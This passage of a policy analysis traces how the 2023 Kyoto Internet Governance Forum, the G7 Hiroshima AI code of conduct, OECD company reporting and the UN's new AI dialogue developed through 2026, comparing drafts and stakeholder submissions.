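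The session's rapporteurs, Yug Desai and Micah Nanbaan, listed three takeaways: AI governance should include more people, technical standards and certification are essential, and rules must adapt as the technology changes. They also called for cooperation between stakeholder groups, "robust accountability measures", and training, particularly inside companies.

That list does not include the binding agreement or any role for the IGF in creating one. Standards and certification are useful, but they fit a voluntary system as easily as a compulsory one, and the rapporteurs did not say who should hold companies to account. They also left the possibility of AI escaping human control out of their takeaways.

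More than 70 parliamentarians from 38 countries met separately in Kyoto and online. Their joint statement, which the Internet Governance Forum reproduced, called for a "strong legislative and regulatory framework" for the digital world and welcomed the EU's work on its AI Act. It also called for AI governance to ensure "human control in the design and use of AI". It did not define human control, so the phrase could cover both an official checking a benefits decision and the ability to shut down a dangerous system. Like the rapporteurs' list, the statement was not binding, but its signatories were legislators.

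### How much of the forum was about AI

Some people left Kyoto with the impression that the forum had been about little besides AI. Larry Magid (2023) wrote in *UN Internet Governance Forum Focuses on AI* that officials and policy experts around the world seemed "fixated" on generative AI. He had moderated one of several panels on it, which may have influenced his view.

The official statistics classify sessions by format, not subject, so they do not show how many of the 78 workshops and 44 lightning talks concerned AI. They do show that one of the five high-level sessions and one of the six main sessions were devoted to AI.

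The national, regional and youth versions of the IGF also provide some indirect evidence, because their organisers choose subjects after asking their own communities. The Internet Governance Forum compared 88 of their 2023 programmes and found that internet access and inclusion came first. New technologies, with AI the most prominent among them, came next, roughly level with cybersecurity. Generative AI was clearly a major topic in Kyoto and had the prime minister's attention, but the available numbers do not show that it dominated the programme.

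### What went into the Kyoto Messages

The forum's main written outcome is the *Kyoto IGF Messages* (2023), which covers all eight themes. Session organisers submitted their main takeaways, and the IGF secretariat turned these into a draft for public comment. Nobody negotiated the text or voted on it. A disclaimer describes it as "a summary of points raised" that does not necessarily reflect the views of the UN Secretariat. A message therefore shows that somebody made a point in Kyoto and the secretariat kept it, but not how many participants agreed.

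The AI chapter contains 15 messages under four headings. Under "global cooperation", the secretariat wrote that high-level talks and "curated expert groups" need to be balanced with discussions open to everyone. The description fits the G7, though the secretariat did not name it there. It also asked the many bodies working on AI policy to coordinate, and governments in the Global South to pay more attention to safe development.

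Under "governance", the messages cite the Hiroshima AI Process approvingly as part of the "considerable progress" on global principles. It is the only AI governance initiative that the chapter names. The next sentence calls for a move from writing principles to putting them into practice. Another message states that codes of conduct are important but that "regulation is also necessary". The secretariat also wanted clear responsibilities for everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle, and stronger oversight of existing policies. The G7 draft offered neither, so these messages amount to a fair but very polite criticism of it.

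The messages on human rights and development are more general. They include a warning that AI could deepen discrimination and digital divides, and advice not to get "carried away with AI's future promise". Under "generative AI", the secretariat wrote mainly about disinformation, especially during elections, and tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content. Clegg and Walker had discussed many of the same topics at Japan's panel.

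No message in the AI chapter deals with loss of control. The nearest reference is in the cybersecurity chapter, where the secretariat said that ethical principles for using AI in security should emphasise human control. A message in the same chapter suggests that the UN could help create institutions able to "translate principles into binding standards and regulations". The organisers of the main AI session had set out this aim in almost the same words beforehand, but the AI chapter leaves it out.

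The secretariat's draft of the Internet Governance Forum's *Kyoto Messages* (2023) is dated 20 October, so G7 officials had at most ten days to consider it before they published the code. The AI chapter barely changed between this draft and the final version. "Citizen's everyday lives" became "people's everyday lives", and the secretariat added one message saying that discussions of digital governance should not be confined to experts.

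## The G7 code and the UN debate after Kyoto

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders published two voluntary texts for organisations that develop advanced AI. The guiding principles are eleven headings, each briefly explained. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has nearly the same eleven headings, which the G7 calls actions, and gives much more detail on how to carry them out. The G7 asks developers to match their efforts to the risk and lets governments apply the code in different ways, in keeping with the spring compromise.

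### The eleven actions

Action 1 is the longest. Developers should test a system throughout its life, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The G7 listed the risks they should pay attention to:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- dangers to health and safety, including AI control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
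- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community.

After release, developers should watch for misuse and might offer prizes to people who report flaws. They should publish a transparency report, including red-teaming results, for every significant new release. They should also tell other organisations and public authorities about dangerous capabilities, train their staff in risk management, and restrict access to model weights. The other actions concern labels for AI-generated content, safety research, AI for social problems, technical standards and data.

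The table compares the code with September's ten elements and with the draft principles from the G7's informal meeting in Kyoto, which the European Commission published on 13 October.

| No. | September element | New in the October draft | New in the final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety measures before release | Internal and independent testing throughout the life cycle | List of risks to test for |
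| 2 | Finding vulnerabilities after release | Incidents and patterns of misuse | Prizes for reporting flaws |
| 3 | Public reports on capabilities and limits | Transparency reports for significant releases | Examples of what to report |
| 4 | Information sharing | Reporting of incidents | Shared standards; protection of intellectual property |
| 5 | Disclosure of risk management plans | Putting the policies into practice | Staff training and regular updates |
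| 6 | Security against cyberattacks and insiders | Physical security | Stricter handling of model weights |
| 7 | Watermarks or similar techniques | Data identifying the model or service | Only "where technically feasible" |
| 8 | Research on societal, environmental and safety risks | "Security" in place of "environmental" | Environmental and climate impacts, in the detail |
| 9 | AI for climate, health and education | Support for digital literacy | Public education; work with community groups |
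| 10 | Development of and alignment with technical standards | Adoption only "where appropriate" | Standards for testing, security and reporting |
| 11 | None | Data input controls and audits | "Measures and protections" instead of controls and audits |

The G7 did most of the restructuring on or before the day of the panel. The G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), apparently an earlier copy of the October draft, already has all eleven headings. It also contains leftovers from editing, such as "this AI technology these technologies".

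On 9 October, Doreen Bogdan-Martin referred to technical standards as "point 10". They were tenth in the ministers' September list, which used letters instead of numbers, and they are tenth in the October draft and the code, so her remark doesn't show which text she had seen. It is consistent with the G7 having added the item on data at the end without changing the earlier order.

The October draft was for the principles, so comparing it with the code has limits. A detail that appears only in the code is not necessarily a response to anyone, since the G7 may already have had it in an unpublished draft of the code. Changes to the headings are better evidence of a response. The qualification on watermarking and the new title of item 11 also appear in the finished principles, so the G7 must have made both changes between 13 and 30 October.

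### What became of the panel's proposals

Vint Cerf wanted developers to disclose where their training material came from. On this point, the G7 code is weaker than the October draft under discussion in Kyoto. In the draft, the G7 supported "appropriate transparency of training datasets". In the code, transparency is only one of several measures that developers "could" take with their data, and the examples of what to put in a transparency report do not include training sources.

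Jun Murai called for an independent third party in answer to a question about whether companies follow the code, but the G7 appointed nobody to check that. Action 1 includes independent testing, but this concerns the safety of a system and was already in the October draft. The G7 also repeated the draft's promise to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others. It had probably drafted that promise before Murai spoke, because Arisa Ema's question to him used much the same words. The code does have a new paragraph encouraging companies to assess themselves, which Murai had also recommended.

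The code contains none of the commitments on connectivity and the gender gap that Bogdan-Martin had requested. She had also suggested making technical standards a precondition for following the code, but developers are only "encouraged" to contribute to standards and use them where appropriate. The code came closest to her requests on skills, expanding the October draft's few words on digital literacy into a passage on educating the public, including students and workers. Kent Walker had also spoken about AI literacy, so this passage is perhaps the panel's most likely effect on the code.

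Luciano Mazza's phrase "inclusive by design" is also missing from the code. In the statement they issued with it, the leaders mentioned closing digital divides and achieving digital inclusion (G7, 2023), but only as a hope for the whole process, and they gave developers no matching duty. The code does address Denise Wong's concern for companies that build on someone else's model, since transparency reports should be clear enough for those companies to use, but this was also in the October draft.

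Action 1 of the code also lists the risk of models copying themselves, which the forum largely ignored. The speakers in Kyoto probably did not persuade the G7 to include it.

### Other explanations for the edits

The European Commission ran a one-week survey to inform the EU's position in the G7 talks. The form, which survives with the consulting firm EY's answers (2023), had a question on each of the eleven principles and asked whether an international organisation, national bodies or the companies themselves should monitor compliance. EY wanted companies to assess themselves, with independent checks in high-risk cases. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* says that the survey informed the final principles but does not link it to particular edits.

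The United States took comments as well, through its patent office and the State and Commerce departments, according to Jones Day's *Draft Principles On Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). One submission matches the later changes strikingly well. On 24 October, SIIA (2023), a trade association for the software and information industry, asked the US government to seek the following:

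- **Scope:** SIIA wanted the principles to cover only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The October draft covered "advanced AI systems", and the code covers "the most advanced" ones.
- **Watermarking:** SIIA pointed out that the technology was unfinished and unreliable for text. The G7 added "where technically feasible" and a call for more research.
- **Training data:** SIIA wanted to replace item 11 with a statement about complying with existing copyright law, because courts were still deciding what developers may use. The G7 kept the item but took "controls and audits" out of its title.
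- **Information sharing:** SIIA asked for limits to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. The code has a new line protecting intellectual property.

The G7 kept the passage on independent testing, although SIIA had argued that such testing should not be the default for all advanced systems. Six days was also very little time for one submission to pass through Washington and then seven governments and the EU. Other companies had probably made the same points earlier, and some governments may have agreed with them anyway. Still, SIIA's requests match the edits better than the panel's proposals do.

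Civil society groups had less success. Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, proposed a twelfth principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI. Under the code, developers should work with community groups to identify problems that AI might solve, but this gives them no say over the AI itself. The G7 also provided no way for victims to complain, an omission Kris Shrishak had criticised.

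Japan's own consultation came too late to affect the code. It opened on 24 October and closed on 5 November, six days after the leaders published the final text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. Japan planned to use the answers for the wider framework due at the end of the year.

The digital ministers completed that framework on 1 December. It consists of an OECD report on generative AI, principles for all AI actors, the code, and joint projects (G7, 2023). The ministers extended the eleven principles, where relevant, to companies that deploy AI and people who use it. They added a twelfth, under which everyone should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, and share information about new risks. Skills had come up repeatedly in Kyoto, and Japan had scheduled the forum to feed into this stage.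 But the ministers thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" without naming any, so the origin of the twelfth principle remains uncertain.

### From a code to company reports

The G7 then sought support beyond its members. In May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, 2024). Its members support the "spirit" of the process but take on no legal duties. By October 2025, the group had 57 countries and one region, along with 26 partner organisations (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*, 2025).

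The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, by which time Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted "66 countries and region" and 38 partner organisations. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) lists Ema and Wong among the moderators, so some of the Kyoto panel had stayed involved. Brazil attended only as an observer. The group adopted an action plan for the year, again on a voluntary basis (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

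A system for monitoring the code took longer to set up. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to track who applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it on 7 February 2025. Companies answer questions based on the eleven actions, and the OECD publishes their answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. The system falls short of the independent monitor Murai had in mind, but it lets readers compare companies' answers.

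Thirteen companies had pledged to take part by the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Preferred Networks, which had spoken at Iida's session in Kyoto. Meta, which had been on both of Japan's panels, was not among them. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, although Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of the results for the OECD covered 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and Fujitsu reported, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

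Twenty-five is a small number for a code intended for the whole world, though it includes several of the most important developers. The OECD (2026) released a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It is simpler for small companies, has separate questions for those that build models and those that use them, and takes account of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many small firms. Anthropic and Meta are not on the list the OECD published with the launch, but companies can report at any time. The OECD's next analysis will include reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

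The code is still the basis for company reports, but the G7's newer work is about access and security. At their June 2026 summit in Evian, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how such models could affect financial stability. On 20 October, the digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI (the most capable systems), and the chair issued a statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that one option was a specialised high-level group.

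### The case for the UN

Other bodies besides the G7 could write the world's AI rules, and several speakers in Kyoto wanted the work to move elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the forum with a video message announcing a high-level advisory body on AI. According to the forum's captions, it would make preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation planned for 2024, would then set out principles and actions for digital technology in general.

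Mazza was the most direct, saying that the discussion should move "in due course" to multilateral bodies and urging countries to "double their bet on multilateralism". He argued that separate institutions could produce conflicting rules and that poorer countries needed help to build their own expertise. Bogdan-Martin asked the G7 to use the UN "as a catalyst for progress" and offered the ITU's annual AI for Good summit as a place to exchange experience.

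Wong wanted the G7 to hear from more countries, but her examples were smaller groups, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Forum of Small States. Governments with little influence of their own can speak together through these groups. Indonesia's Nezar Patria looked to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for basic norms. None of these speakers asked the G7 to stop its work.

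The IGF also had defenders. Guterres wanted to elevate its work and align it better with other digital bodies' work. Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, asked participants how the forum could best support the Compact's preparation and follow-up. The IGF's policy network on AI had recommended strengthening the forum. This was partly self-interested, because the General Assembly was due to review the IGF's mandate in 2025.

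The main argument for the G7 was speed, as Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank had said in Kyoto, and he proved largely right. The G7 finished its code just over five months after its leaders' instruction. The UN took nearly three years from Guterres's announcement to hold the first meeting of its new AI forum, but every member state had a part in setting that forum up.

### A separate UN forum for AI

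The advisory body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments and other groups. Member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that month. They also recognised the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, but did not put it in charge of the AI dialogue. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

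The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. Like the IGF, it included companies, academics, civil society and the technical community as well as governments. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The scientific panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI systems could do.

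The panel had written its report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Participants called for moving from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The IGF secretariat had written something similar in the Kyoto Messages nearly three years earlier. Guterres said any future agreement would have to be "worthy of global trust". Xinhua reported appeals and priorities from Geneva, but no new rules for developers.

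The General Assembly made the IGF permanent in December 2025, which settled the question Li had raised in Kyoto about its survival. Participants can still discuss AI there, but governments now have a separate UN venue for the subject.

Governments have yet to decide how to use the UN forum. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, pointed out that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. By November 2026, new co-chairs were preparing the second Dialogue, due to take place in New York in 2027. The center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) advised the co-chairs to use the scientific panel's work to guide their consultations and plan the meeting.
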